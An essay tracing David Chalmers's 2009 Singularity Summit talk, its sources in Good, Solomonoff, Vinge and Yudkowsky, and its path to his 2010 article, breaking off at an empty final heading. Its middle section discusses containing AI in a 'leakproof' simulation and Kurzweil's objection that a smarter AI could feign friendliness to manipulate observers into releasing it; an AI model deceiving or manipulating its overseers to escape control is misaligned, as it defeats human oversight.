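# David Chalmers's 2009 Singularity Summit talk and how analytic philosophers took up the singularity

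## The singularity before 2009 and who discussed it

The singularity is a hypothetical process in which machines more intelligent than people design still more intelligent machines, and so on until intelligence far exceeds the human level. The statistician I. J. Good set out the reasoning in 1965. For the next four decades, most of the people who discussed it were computer scientists, science fiction writers and members of internet forums, and very few were philosophers. In October 2009 David Chalmers, a philosopher known for his work on consciousness, spoke about it at the Singularity Summit in New York. He turned the talk into a long article for the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2010, and in 2012 the journal published 26 commentaries on the article by philosophers, AI researchers and others, along with his reply.

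Philosophers may have taken up the singularity on their own, or because people already committed to the idea asked them to. Which is true depends partly on what the idea had become by 2009 and who had kept discussing it.

### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the claim that human survival depends on building an "ultraintelligent machine" early. He meant a machine that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. His argument takes only a few sentences, and Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, filled in the steps between them:

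1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. So an ultraintelligent machine would be better than any human at designing machines.
3. So it could design a machine more intelligent than the best that humans can design.
4. If humans designed the ultraintelligent machine, it is itself no better than the best that humans can design. So it could design a machine more intelligent than itself.
5. The same reasoning applies to the new machine, and to the one after that.
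6. If every machine does what it is capable of, the result is a series of ever more intelligent machines.

Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to ...". Chalmers quotes the passage but stops just before this condition.

Good had discussed the idea three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He guessed that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Reaching the level of a baby would then probably be possible at many times the expense, and that of a baby Newton for a little more money. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one, at which point he expected "an explosive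 development in science". He saw two possible obstacles. A selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, in which case he suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. Machine intelligence might also have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that it does not. He guessed the date would be 1978, but by 1965 he said only that the machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century.

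### The speed explosion

Good's argument does not specify how long each generation of machines takes. A second argument, the speed explosion, starts from the steady improvement of computers and concerns how the pace changes once machines, rather than people, do the improving.

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff gave the first mathematical treatment that Chalmers cites. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, let $c$ stand for the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, with $c=1$ at the start. He let $x$ stand for the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and $R$ for the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then

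$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx, \qquad \frac{d \ln x}{dt} = Ac.$$

The left-hand equation describes money buying researchers, more of them as computing gets cheaper. The right-hand one describes computing getting cheaper in proportion to the number of researchers at work on it. Solomonoff took the cost of computing to halve every four years with the community at its starting size, which makes $A$ about 0.173. Together the equations give

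$$\frac{dc}{dt} = R + \frac{A(c^2-1)}{2}.$$

Because growth here depends on the square of the community's size, it is faster than exponential and reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive $R$. This takes about 4.5 years when $R=1$, 11 years when $R=0.1$, and 21.5 years when $R=0.01$.

Solomonoff's scenario used the middle value. He estimated that ten thousand machines with the power of a human brain would cost $100 billion in 1985 and $100 million forty years later. Spending $10 million a year from then on would lead to the infinity about 11 years later. He did not believe this would happen, writing that an infinity in science usually means that the equations are ceasing to hold, and he identified the continued fall in computing costs as the assumption to watch. He instead expected the scientific community to become at least a hundred times larger, which he thought was enough to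 produce "future shock".

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who became a central figure among believers in the singularity, put the idea more simply in a web article of 1996, "Staring into the Singularity". Suppose computing speed doubles every time the designers put in two years of work. Once the designers are AIs running on those same computers, each doubling also doubles how fast they work, so the next two years' worth of design takes half the calendar time. The design cycles last two years, one year, six months, three months and so on:

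$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \cdots = \frac{2}{1-\tfrac{1}{2}} = 4 \text{ years}.$$

The running total goes 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 years, and the gap to 4 halves with each doubling. After ten doublings, the machines are 1,024 times faster than at the start, and infinitely many more doublings have to fit into the remaining time, about a day and a half.

Chalmers pointed out that an intelligence explosion and a speed explosion don't require each other. Each machine might take a century to design a more intelligent one, or machines that design chips might produce ever faster successors that are no more intelligent. In his example of the two combined, each generation is twice as fast as the last and 10% more intelligent, and both quantities pass every finite level within four years. He granted that the known laws of physics rule this out, because they limit speed and intelligence. But he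 argued that human brains are probably nowhere near those limits, so the process could still produce machines far faster and more intelligent than people.

The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion depends entirely on the premise about doubling, and writers sympathetic to the argument have been wary of that premise. Yudkowsky later marked his article obsolete and dropped the argument from hardware trends. Chalmers thought software, not hardware, was the main bottleneck to human-level AI, so he did not base his dates on hardware trends.

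### One word, several claims

In a 1958 recollection of John von Neumann, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam described a conversation about technological progress that seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the term its present use in a 1983 opinion article. His paper *Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), first presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, brought the term to a wider public. Vinge said there that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* reached a still larger audience.

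These writers did not all mean the same thing by "singularity," and Chalmers distinguished three senses. In the loose sense, ever faster technological change leads to consequences that nobody can predict. In the very strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity, as in the four-year sum. Chalmers used the moderate sense throughout and took it to be the core of the idea. It refers to an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism, whether or not there is also a speed explosion and whether or not either goes to infinity.

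Yudkowsky sorted the field into schools of thought in a 2007 post on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Chalmers associates the accelerating-change school with Kurzweil, the event-horizon school with Vinge, and the intelligence-explosion school with Good. The accelerating-change school holds that technological change feeds on itself, while we intuitively expect it to continue at the pace we are used to. Vinge thought that the arrival of superhuman minds would make the future impossible for us to predict.

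The science fiction writer Damien Broderick (2012) complained that commentators, Chalmers included, deny Vinge credit for having the idea first by citing von Neumann and Good. Broderick has a case if the singularity is a point beyond which the future can't be foreseen. His case is much weaker on Chalmers's moderate sense, and Vinge himself weakens it further, since he wrote that Good had "captured the essence of the runaway". Vinge thought Good had missed the danger, because a machine that intelligent would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He read von Neumann as talking about ordinary progress, without superhuman minds. John W. Campbell's 1932 story "The Last Evolution" described the mechanism before any of them. In it, people under attack from aliens build machines that design ever smarter machines until they can win the war.

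### Mailing lists, an institute and its Summits

Much of the talk in the 1990s took place on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped that technology would overcome human limits. In November 1996, Yudkowsky (1996) used *Sites* to announce his article to readers who had "ever heard the phrase 'Transhuman' or 'Singularity'", and proposed getting to the singularity as fast as possible as an interim meaning of life. A discussion in September 1998 had a different tone. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) spent two weeks debating Vinge's version of the idea, starting with whether humans could understand a posthuman at all, and Vinge himself joined in. Two of the participants, the economist Robin Hanson and Broderick, wrote commentaries on Chalmers's article in 2012.

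The Singularity Institute grew out of this milieu. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky 1999) proposed an institution to help bring the singularity about, and a later note in the same document dates the institute's creation to July 2000. Its emphasis later shifted, and *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gave its aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. A singularitarian, someone who expects a singularity and works to bring it about or make it go well, was therefore not necessarily optimistic about it.

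The institute presented itself to the public through the Singularity Summits. In July 2009, McCabe (2009) posted a press release, *Ray Kurzweil and David Chalmers to Headline Singularity Summit 2009*, to another mailing list. It described the New York meeting as the fourth annual Summit and the earlier ones as San Francisco Bay Area events. The programme mixed believers with people known for their work in other fields. Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel were to speak, as were the psychologists Philip Tetlock of Berkeley and Gary Marcus of New York University, and a bioengineer from MIT. Chalmers was one of several academics invited, which makes his invitation look more like part of a general effort to recruit respectable speakers than a special approach to philosophers, though the release does not establish which it was.

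### Where the philosophers were

Chalmers thought that the singularity should have interested academic philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers, but had not. He wrote that few people appreciated Good's article when it came out, and that later discussion took place mostly in internet forums, popular books and media, and the Singularity Institute's workshops. He suggested that the idea's speculative flavour had put academics off, which is a plausible guess. Good's lapsed forecasts of 1978 and 2000 probably also discouraged them. Uziel Awret, the guest editor of the 2012 symposium, agreed that academics had neglected the idea. In *Introduction* (2012), he called Chalmers the first to give it a detailed and comprehensive philosophical analysis, though he had planned the symposium with Chalmers and was hardly neutral.

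Although the singularity was discussed mostly outside universities, several of the main authors had academic posts. Good signed his 1965 article from Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory, and Vinge belonged to the mathematics department at San Diego State University. But the subject lacked journals that expected papers on it and colleagues who felt obliged to answer them. Chalmers also listed exceptions: Hanson; the roboticist Hans Moravec; the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had organised two symposia on superintelligent machines; and Nick Bostrom, the only one of the four who worked mainly in philosophy. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* made the case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century.

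Philosophers had already debated whether a machine could match the human mind. J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems, that human minds are more sophisticated than any machine. Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1972 that no computer could emulate human thought, and John Searle argued in 1980 that even a successful emulation of the brain need not have a mind. Good assumed that a machine could match the human mind and asked what would happen next, a question hardly any philosopher had taken up.

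Chalmers brought to the subject the methods of analytic philosophy, the dominant tradition in English-speaking philosophy departments. Analytic philosophers like to write an argument out as numbered premises and a conclusion, check that the conclusion follows, and then dispute the premises one at a time. If the conclusion follows, anyone who rejects it has to say which premise is false and accept whatever else that denial commits them to. Someone who finds Good's intelligence explosion far-fetched therefore has to reject a specific premise of his argument. They might deny that skill at design keeps rising with intelligence, or that machines will do whatever they are capable of, but they would then have to defend that denial. This method does not show that the premises are true, and Chalmers said that he did not have a knockdown argument. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), he recalled that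 others had discussed his main themes at length, often in non-academic forums and without much rigour, and that he had wanted to make the discussion clearer and bring it to philosophers and scientists.

### Four questions about influence

A single question about whether philosophers came on their own runs several things together, and the answers can come apart.

- **Where did the philosopher get the idea?** It might have come from a book, a teacher, a website or private reflection. The evidence is mostly memory, which is weak here, because people forget where they picked an idea up and may sincerely believe that they invented it.
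- **What prompted the writing?** Someone can find a subject interesting for years and publish nothing until a conference invitation sets a deadline. Acknowledgements and dates are better evidence on this point than on the origin of the idea.
- **Whose ideas does the writing use?** An invited speaker might draw only on arguments from the philosophy of mind, while a philosopher whom nobody invited might take the whole framework from Good and Yudkowsky. The text and its references can largely settle this.
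- **Who read it?** A paper for philosophers may find its readers among AI researchers or singularitarians, in which case it has done little to bring philosophers in, however independent its author was.

An invitation is direct evidence only of what prompted a philosopher to write. A philosopher could have written a paper because the Singularity Institute invited it, without getting the idea from anyone connected with the institute, or could have written unprompted about an idea taken directly from the Extropians list.

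## How Chalmers came to the subject, from the early 1990s to the invitation

Chalmers has twice explained in print how he became interested in the singularity. In the first footnote of his 2010 article, he wrote that the ideas first interested him as a student, that he first heard of the "singularity" by name in 1997, and that the invitation to the 2009 Summit "spurred" him to think about them further. His 2012 reply opens with a longer explanation that adds people, places and a television programme. The two explanations agree, but both are his own, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate. Other records confirm some of the details.

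### Indiana, a television programme and a website

Chalmers started out in mathematics. In *How Dave Chalmers Invented the "Hard Problem"*, the journalist John Horgan reports that Chalmers transferred from Oxford to Indiana University to do a doctorate under Douglas Hofstadter, and that his thesis became his first book, *The Conscious Mind*. Hofstadter ran an AI lab at Indiana, and Chalmers says he first thought about an intelligence explosion during his time in the lab in the early 1990s.

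The machines of the time probably did not prompt those thoughts. In a *Q&A* with Washington University in St. Louis, he recalled how primitive AI systems then were, and a saying that a year of work in the field was enough to make you believe in God. But Good's argument is about what a sufficiently intelligent machine could do, so a student could find it convincing however badly existing machines worked.

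Chalmers wrote that, like many people, he felt he had come up with the argument himself (he had "the phenomenology of having thought up the idea myself"), but he thought others had probably influenced him. For example, he already knew *Mind Children*, the 1988 book in which the roboticist Hans Moravec discusses the idea. He wrote that the idea came to him in Hofstadter's laboratory, but he did not credit Hofstadter with it. Hofstadter's own symposia on superintelligent machines came later, in 1999 and 2000.

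The earliest dated evidence of Chalmers's interest in the subject is a piece on the future of AI that the Australian current affairs show *Lateline* ran in August 1996. Maxine McKew interviewed Chalmers and the AI researchers Rod Brooks and Doug Lenat. Chalmers lists the programme on his website, on the page *conversations, debates, and panels*. By his own description, at 28:15 he sets out the key idea of the singularity, before he had heard the term. In 2012, he recalled having argued "vigorously" for the possibility.

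The broadcast is better evidence than either recollection because it has a date and anyone can check the passage in the recording. If Chalmers describes the passage correctly, he held the idea thirteen years before the Summit and before he had read anything by Yudkowsky. The broadcast doesn't show that he reached it unaided, since Good's article (1965), Moravec's book (1988) and Vinge's paper (1993) were all in print by August 1996.

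Chalmers found Yudkowsky's website in 1997. There he learned the word "singularity" and first encountered the combination of an intelligence explosion and a speed explosion. He was fascinated by the thought that all of human history might converge to a single point, and he took this to be essential to the singularity. He wrote in 2012 that he was a little disappointed to see the idea become less prominent in later discussions. He had played it down in his own article too, since neither his definition of the singularity nor his main argument required a speed explosion.

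### Machine minds in his earlier work

Chalmers is very unlikely to have written an article devoted to the intelligence explosion before 2010, even if he had thought about the idea since the early 1990s. The *Site map* of his website, which sorts his papers by topic, lists nothing on it before the 2010 article, and no talk or conference listed there from before October 2009 has a title on the subject. He could still have mentioned the idea in passing in a paper about something else, since the titles wouldn't show that.

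The same list includes several papers on artificial intelligence. In 1990, Chalmers published two papers on neural networks, one of them on an experiment in "genetic connectionism", which combines neural networks with simulated evolution. In a 1991 paper, he discussed the Chinese room, Searle's thought experiment about a man who follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols without understanding them. In 1992, he criticised the methods of AI research, and from 1994 he worked on what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. "Minds, Machines, and Mathematics" appeared in 1995.

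This work bears on the first step of the argument for a singularity, the claim that there will be machines as intelligent as people. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he had already argued elsewhere against the objections to such machines from Lucas, Dreyfus, Searle and others. So he had defended that step for years as a philosopher of mind, without prompting from singularitarians, but had not published anything about what the machines would do next.

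*The Conscious Mind*, published in 1996, is best known for its argument about philosophical zombies, beings physically identical to people, down to the last atom, but without consciousness. Chalmers argued that such beings are logically possible, and concluded that consciousness is something over and above the physical facts. He did not conclude that a computer could never be conscious, though his argument might seem to imply it.

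Chalmers argued that a computer would be conscious if its parts interacted in the same way as those of a brain. He held that zombies may be logically possible, but that in the actual world laws of nature connect physical systems to consciousness. He thought these laws depend on how a system's parts interact, whatever they are made of.

Some readers saw this conclusion as a reason to reject the argument. Chalmers's page *Reviews and such* summarizes the reasoning of one reviewer, who argued that if a computer could reproduce what neurons do, then a nation of people acting out the neurons could be conscious too. The reviewer found this obviously false and inferred that no computer can reproduce what neurons do. Chalmers defended the possibility of conscious machines in a separate 1995 paper, "Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia". That gave him a position on uploading fourteen years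 before the Singularity Institute advertised him as a speaker on it.

### Chalmers and Yudkowsky on zombies

Chalmers and Yudkowsky had a brief exchange about zombies in 2008. Yudkowsky had attacked the zombie argument at great length on a blog. He pointed out that people say aloud that they are conscious, and that a zombie would say so too, from the same physical causes. He argued that if zombies are possible, then consciousness plays no part in causing people to talk about it, and only a miracle could make what they say about it true. He suggested that the zombie argument might be the most deranged idea in philosophy.

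Chalmers replied in the comments after someone e-mailed him a link. He thought Yudkowsky had attacked the wrong target. The arguments counted against epiphenomenalism, the view that consciousness has no effects on the physical world, and Chalmers did not endorse that view. He believed that someone who accepts the possibility of zombies can instead hold either that a non-physical consciousness acts on the brain or that consciousness is part of the inner nature of matter, which physics describes only from the outside.

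Yudkowsky answered that zombies are possible if and only if epiphenomenalism is true. If consciousness acts on the brain, removing it also removes one of the causes of what people say. Zombies would then write papers about consciousness for no reason, which he considered an incomplete description and not a coherent possibility. Chalmers's distinction is fair, because the two theses differ, but Yudkowsky's reply challenges the first of the two alternatives.

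The exchange did not touch on the intelligence explosion. Chalmers came to it through someone else's e-mail, so he was probably not a regular reader of the blog. The people around Yudkowsky, however, knew Chalmers's work well enough to joke about it. Yudkowsky wrote a spoof film script, *Zombies*, in which officers of a "Bridging Law Enforcement Agency" guard a gate and a man on a motorcycle asks whether they are keeping David Chalmers there. The joke refers to the laws that, in Chalmers's view, connect the physical world to consciousness.

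Before 2009, Chalmers had read Yudkowsky's website and argued with him once about a different subject. In his two accounts, he doesn't mention any work with the Singularity Institute before the invitation.

### The invitation and the billing

The institute gave Chalmers a leading place at its Summit, and its research fellow Yudkowsky was happy with the choice, although he thought Chalmers's most famous argument absurd. In *Singularity Summit 2009 (quick post)*, published that August, Yudkowsky (2009) told readers of the forum Less Wrong that the speakers of note to them would include Chalmers, Robin Hanson and Gary Drescher, a philosopher and AI researcher. He set these apart from "the usual suspects", among them Kurzweil and Thiel, and wrote, "They're really trying to raise the intellectual level this year." His "they" suggests that he had not picked the speakers himself.

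In the comments under *Singularity Summit 2009 (quick post)*, one reader asked whether this was the David Chalmers known for the zombie argument. Yudkowsky called Chalmers probably one of the greatest philosophers of the time, "even if he is insane", explaining that someone who gets nine steps of reasoning out of ten right is much more interesting to read than someone who goes wrong at the second. Another commenter, Aleksei Riikonen, wrote that the Summits' first goal needed to be outreach to smart people outside the community. Riikonen was discussing whether to have a webcast, not why Chalmers was invited, but a well-known philosopher would plainly have served that goal.

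Michael Vassar, the institute's president, came closest to giving an official reason for inviting Chalmers. On 15 July 2009, two days before McCabe posted the press release, the news site KurzweilAI (2009) quoted Vassar as saying that this Summit would include "deeper philosophical issues of consciousness such as mind uploading". He named several other new topics, including life extension, quantum computing and forecasting methods. The institute therefore wanted the philosophy of consciousness on the programme as well as respectable names, and Chalmers was an obvious person to ask.

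Chalmers did not say in either account who sent the invitation. Vassar is the most likely sender. The podcast The Future And You (2009) introduced him as the person responsible for organising the Summit, and a copy of the Singularity Institute's press release (2009) gives his telephone number as the contact. Chalmers also thanked Vassar in the 2010 article for comments on it. This evidence is circumstantial, since Vassar, as president, could have had someone else send the invitation.

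In the release that McCabe posted, the institute introduced Chalmers as the director of the Centre for Consciousness at the Australian National University (ANU) and "one of the world's foremost philosophers". It said he would discuss mind uploading, which it explained as the possibility of transferring human consciousness onto a computer network. It did not mention zombies or his view that consciousness is something beyond the physical.

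Forbes (2009) introduced Chalmers as the Australian philosopher "who advised the *Matrix* film series", probably because of his 2003 essay "The Matrix as Metaphysics". Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009) called him an "NYU philosopher", although he still gave an Australian National University e-mail address in the printed article a year later. He did have other business in New York, since his website lists a conference on action, perception and consciousness at New York University (NYU) in the same month as the summit, which would have made the invitation easier to accept.

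### How much the invitation explains

The *Lateline* recording is solid evidence for Chalmers's claim that he had the idea before he knew the word. He dated the idea to the early 1990s from memory, but his time in Hofstadter's laboratory makes that date plausible. He was right to doubt his memory of where the idea came from, because a student of AI who knew *Mind Children* could easily have absorbed the idea and later felt that he had invented it.

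In 2010, Chalmers gave the year he first heard of the singularity, and in 2012 he added that he had found the term on Yudkowsky's website. This candour about his influences makes the rest of his account more believable, because an author who wanted to look independent of the singularitarians would have had good reason to leave the website out.

The weakest part is his statement that he had always thought the intelligence explosion practically and philosophically important. Neither account mentions anything he did with the idea between 1997 and the invitation, twelve years in which he published steadily on consciousness, meaning and possibility. He may well have believed that the subject mattered, but that belief had not led him to write an article about it.

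Within about a year of the invitation, Chalmers gave a talk and published a long article. The timing fits his own word, "spurred", and it is hard to think of another reason the article appeared in 2010 rather than 2000 or 2005. Without the invitation, he might still have written about uploading, which was close to his work on consciousness, but it seems much less likely that he would have written an article on the intelligence explosion, at least in those years.

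The invitation explains his choice of subject much less well. The institute had advertised a talk on uploading, the topic closest to his published work, but he began with the intelligence explosion, which he had already defended on television in 1996. According to The New Atlantis's live report, he reached uploading only towards the end, and said that this was where it became interesting for him as a philosopher of mind.

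## The talk of 3 October 2009 and its path to print

Chalmers gave his talk, "Simulation and the Singularity", on the first day of the Summit, which attracted about 900 people according to *Will Our Robot Overlords Be Friendly?* in Reason. He mainly proposed that people should evolve artificial intelligence inside a simulated world, which he thought was both the most likely and the safest way to a singularity. Several people who heard the talk published notes on it within a day, and the Singularity Institute later posted a video.

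### Four routes to AI

Chalmers started from Good's argument and used "AI" for machines of human-level intelligence, "AI+" for machines more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for machines far beyond that. *David Chalmers* (2009), a blog post by an audience member, describes "a very formal logical argument" that people can create AI, that AI can create AI+, and that AI+ can create AI++. The talk therefore already had the three steps of the 2010 article.

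To get from AI to AI+, Chalmers thought, people need an extendible method, meaning a way of making an intelligent system that they can easily improve to make a more intelligent one. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because parents can't simply do it better and get geniuses. The British futurist David Wood (2009), in *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation*, noted Chalmers's verdicts on four methods:

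- **Direct programming**, or writing an intelligent program from scratch, was "really hard".
- **Brain emulation** was "not extendible". A more accurate emulation of a brain is a more faithful copy, and no more intelligent than the original.
- **Learning**, in which a simple system improves through experience, was "still hard".
- **Simulated evolution**, in which programs vary and the most intelligent survive, was "where my money is".

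Chalmers favoured evolution because it had already worked once, and Popular Science reported that he stressed human intelligence as the proof of concept. Ari Schulman, who live-blogged the Summit for The New Atlantis, objected that programmers would still have to discover what function an intelligent mind computes. But simulated evolution is attractive because they don't need to know this in advance, as long as they have a test that picks out the more intelligent programs. Time is a more serious problem. Natural selection took hundreds of millions of years, and its success doesn't show that people could repeat it on a computer within any useful period. According to *David Chalmers*, he thought the singularity would take centuries, not decades.

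### A simulated world with no red pills

A simulated world would also give people some control over what evolved there. The New Atlantis reported that Chalmers thought it impractical to build constraints into the AIs, because their behaviour would be too hard to predict. He preferred to monitor new intelligences as they appeared and terminate the undesirable ones.

Chalmers called the ideal a "leakproof singularity" and gave four rules for it: create AI in simulated worlds, no red pills, no external input, and go slow. In the film *The Matrix*, a red pill lets people out of their simulated world. Chalmers worried most about what the AIs might learn about humans. Wood quotes him as saying the key is "preventing information from leaking in", since an AI that understood its human observers could persuade them to release it. The intelligence explosion would take place inside the simulation, as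 the AIs there designed their own successors. According to Popular Science, it might stop there if the first AI to surpass humans realised that creating something smarter than itself was a bad idea.

Chalmers then listed four possible futures for people in a world with AI++: extinction, separation, inferiority and integration. He chose integration, in which we would upload ourselves and then enhance the uploads. He recommended replacing a brain one neuron at a time while the person was awake, and he expected consciousness to continue unchanged throughout. If someone died before uploading was possible, he suggested, a superintelligent AI might reconstruct them from their writings and recordings, and he joked that the best way to prepare for this was to give talks at singularity conferences.

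### Two good reviews and an answer from Kurzweil

Wood named Chalmers the day's star speaker. Schulman, in The New Atlantis, called the talk "far and away the best" of the day, though he found the remarks on ethics "rather suspect". His praise is more impressive because he was a critic of the whole subject and had published an essay called "Why Minds Are Not Like Computers". Both men admired Chalmers for going straight to the argument for a singularity. Schulman thought the competition was weak, complaining that many of the speakers seemed to have brought talks from elsewhere and added a few words about the singularity at the beginning and end.

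Kurzweil closed the day with a response to the other speakers and, according to The New Atlantis (2009), addressed much of what Chalmers had said. He replied that nobody expects to emulate a brain and stop there, and that the engineering work would teach people how intelligence works. Schulman doubted this, because someone can copy a thing in fine detail without understanding its overall structure. Kurzweil also considered some of Chalmers's questions unimportant, though he defended the value of philosophical questions in general.

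Kurzweil's best objection was to the leakproof world. He argued, *Reason* reported, that people would have to look inside the simulation to find out whether an AI was friendly. An AI much smarter than its observers would become aware of them and manipulate them into letting it out, perhaps by pretending to be friendly.

Wood's readers raised further problems. Martin Budden thought it repugnant to cage an intelligence, an objection that applies even if the simulation works perfectly. He predicted that an intelligence raised without human contact would see people as its jailers, whereas one that grew up among them might regard them as dim-witted parents. The writer Gwern pointed out that ordinary software can often detect that it is running on a simulated computer, and that attackers have found many ways to exploit such systems, which gives a practical reason to doubt that the simulation would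 work perfectly.

### From West Point to Oxford

In the article's first footnote, Chalmers thanked audiences at eight later talks and discussions, held at the West Point military academy, the City University of New York, New York University, Delhi, the Australian National University, Tucson, Oxford and the University of New South Wales. Most were at universities, so within months he was presenting the idea to people who had not chosen to attend a conference about it.

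At West Point, Chalmers discussed with cadets and staff whether the American government might try to prevent people from creating AI or AI+ because of the risks. They agreed that it would not, since prevention would only make a foreign power more likely to create them first. Chalmers described this exchange in a footnote and added that an arms race might follow once governments understood the stakes.

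The philosopher Richard Brown heard the talk at CUNY in November 2009. In *The Singularity and Simulation*, on The Brains Blog, he called its general line "very persuasive" if one thinks AI is possible at all. He had also asked Chalmers about the possibility that we live in a simulation. In that case we are AI ourselves, and if AI leads to AI+ within years, AI+ should have appeared long ago. It hasn't, so we might have some evidence that we are not simulated. Chalmers answered that those years are measured in the world running the simulation, where our whole history might last a few seconds.

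A commenter, Gualtiero, suspected that believers in the singularity assume that more powerful computers will be more intelligent, and that more intelligent computers will be conscious. Brown replied that Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't require conscious machines, only machines that reason better than we do. Brown went on to write one of the 2012 commentaries, so the CUNY talk reached at least one philosopher who later published on the subject.

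A draft of the article was online by 9 April 2010, when Danaylov (2010) linked to it in *Philosopher David Chalmers on the Singularity*. In his announcement, reproduced in Integral Options' *David Chalmers* (2010), Chalmers described the paper as a written version of the Summit talk, called himself "still an amateur on these topics" and asked for feedback. He then spoke at the Tucson consciousness conference and, on 10 May, at Oxford. Oxford Martin School's *Lecture* (2010) lists the Oxford event's organisers as the Oxford Centre for Neuroethics and the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom ran. The Oxford invitation therefore again came partly from people who already took the singularity seriously.

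### Pigliucci's attack

Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher and former biologist, heard the same CUNY talk as Brown and thought it abysmal. On his blog, Rationally Speaking, he wrote that Chalmers read too much science fiction and that performances like this give philosophy a bad name. He also made fun of Chalmers's hair. Among the jokes were several objections:

- Chalmers extrapolated from the growth of computing power, although nobody understands the causes of intelligence well enough to know whether the trend will continue.
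- He refused to define AI, AI+ and AI++.
- He gave no reasons for his premises and left it to others to disprove them.
- He qualified every premise with "absent defeaters", and a defeater was anything that might get in the way. The argument then amounts to saying that something will happen unless something stops it.
- When people asked what intelligence is, he retreated to an unspecified quantity "G".

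Chalmers denied in the question period that he had spoken of extrapolation at all. Pigliucci checked with some colleagues afterward, and they remembered Chalmers using the word several times.

Other people's notes count against some of these complaints. Brown, at the same talk, heard Chalmers support the first premise by arguing that evolution produced intelligence by chance, so people should be able to produce it with some deliberate design. Wood had recorded Chalmers defining his terms at the Summit, and one of Pigliucci's readers made the same point, with a link to a video of the talk. Chalmers may have been less careful at CUNY.

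The complaint about defeaters was fair if Chalmers described them as loosely as Pigliucci reported. In the article, Chalmers limited defeaters to whatever prevents intelligent systems from using a capacity they already have, and remarked that a broader definition would make the conclusion "near-trivial". He also sorted them into failures of motivation and unfavourable circumstances, the kind of classification Pigliucci had asked for. Chalmers credits nobody in the passage, so he may have been answering Pigliucci, someone else at one of the talks, or a doubt of his own.

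Pigliucci also suspected that human intelligence is not algorithmic, at least not in the way computer programs are. A reader replied that scientists can model any chain of causes on a computer, whether in a tornado or a brain, and that denying this comes close to believing in magic. Pigliucci answered that he meant only that brains are not directly analogous to computers, and that none of this came near Chalmers's "wild conclusions". In the article, Chalmers avoided the dispute by allowing that an AI need not be a computational system.

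In Rationally Speaking (2011), Pigliucci was still "underwhelmed" by Chalmers and promised to challenge him in an academic publication, but he was not among the commentators in the 2012 symposium.

### What changed between the talk and the article

Chalmers dropped the word "simulation" from the title. Throughout the Summit talk, Wood had felt that our own universe might be a simulation of the kind Chalmers was describing, and at CUNY Chalmers raised the possibility that our creator was about to switch us off. He discussed that possibility only in a footnote in the article.

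His preference for evolution also weakened. In the article, he doubted only that direct programming would succeed, and he treated learning and evolution as equally plausible. He also now worried that systems selected for their ability to reproduce would be unlikely to defer to another species. He came to think better of brain emulation. He still considered it non-extendible, but the article's first maxim is to build human-based AI if possible, because emulated people would share human values. He also allowed that emulations could teach us how thinking works and so lead to AI+, much as Kurzweil had argued on stage. By 2012, Chalmers thought that evolution should play only a "secondary role" in the argument that AI is possible, and that the argument should rest mainly on emulation.

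The leakproof singularity appears to have changed the most between the talk and the article. At the Summit it was the centre of Chalmers's plan, but in the article he called it "an unattainable ideal", though still worth approximating with early systems. He may have had these doubts from the start. Three days after the talk, Darren Reynolds told Wood's readers that Chalmers himself had said a leakproof simulation would be very difficult to achieve and also pointless, because no information could come out. Chalmers used the same word, "pointless", for the same reason in the article. He therefore probably raised the problem in the talk with less emphasis, and several listeners missed it. Kurzweil's objection may have encouraged Chalmers to stress the problem, but he did not credit Kurzweil with it.

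He also dropped the plan to terminate undesirable AIs. If they were conscious, he wrote, switching off their world would be genocide, so he suggested slowing down the simulation instead. Popular Science had already mentioned genocide in connection with pulling the plug, which suggests he had raised the issue at the Summit.

The formal analysis of the intelligence explosion developed between the talk and the article. Schulman's notes on the Summit talk mention self-amplifying intelligence, but the quantity G first appears in Pigliucci's post a month later, along with Chalmers's admission that it needed more work. In the article, G is any capacity, such as skill at programming, that increases along with the ability to create systems that have it. The article also gives exact definitions and a short proof that G would explode, which were probably new.

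The discussion of personal identity grew from a few remarks near the end of the talk to more than ten of the article's 59 pages. Chalmers wrote in his announcement that he had largely avoided the topic before because it confused him too much. Ronald Bailey reported in Reason that Chalmers told the Summit an upload with the same functional organisation as the original would be the same person. In the article, Chalmers rejects this claim because an exact twin would have the same organisation as him but be a different person. Bailey may have confused identity with consciousness, which Chalmers thought depends on organisation alone.

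### Who shaped the text

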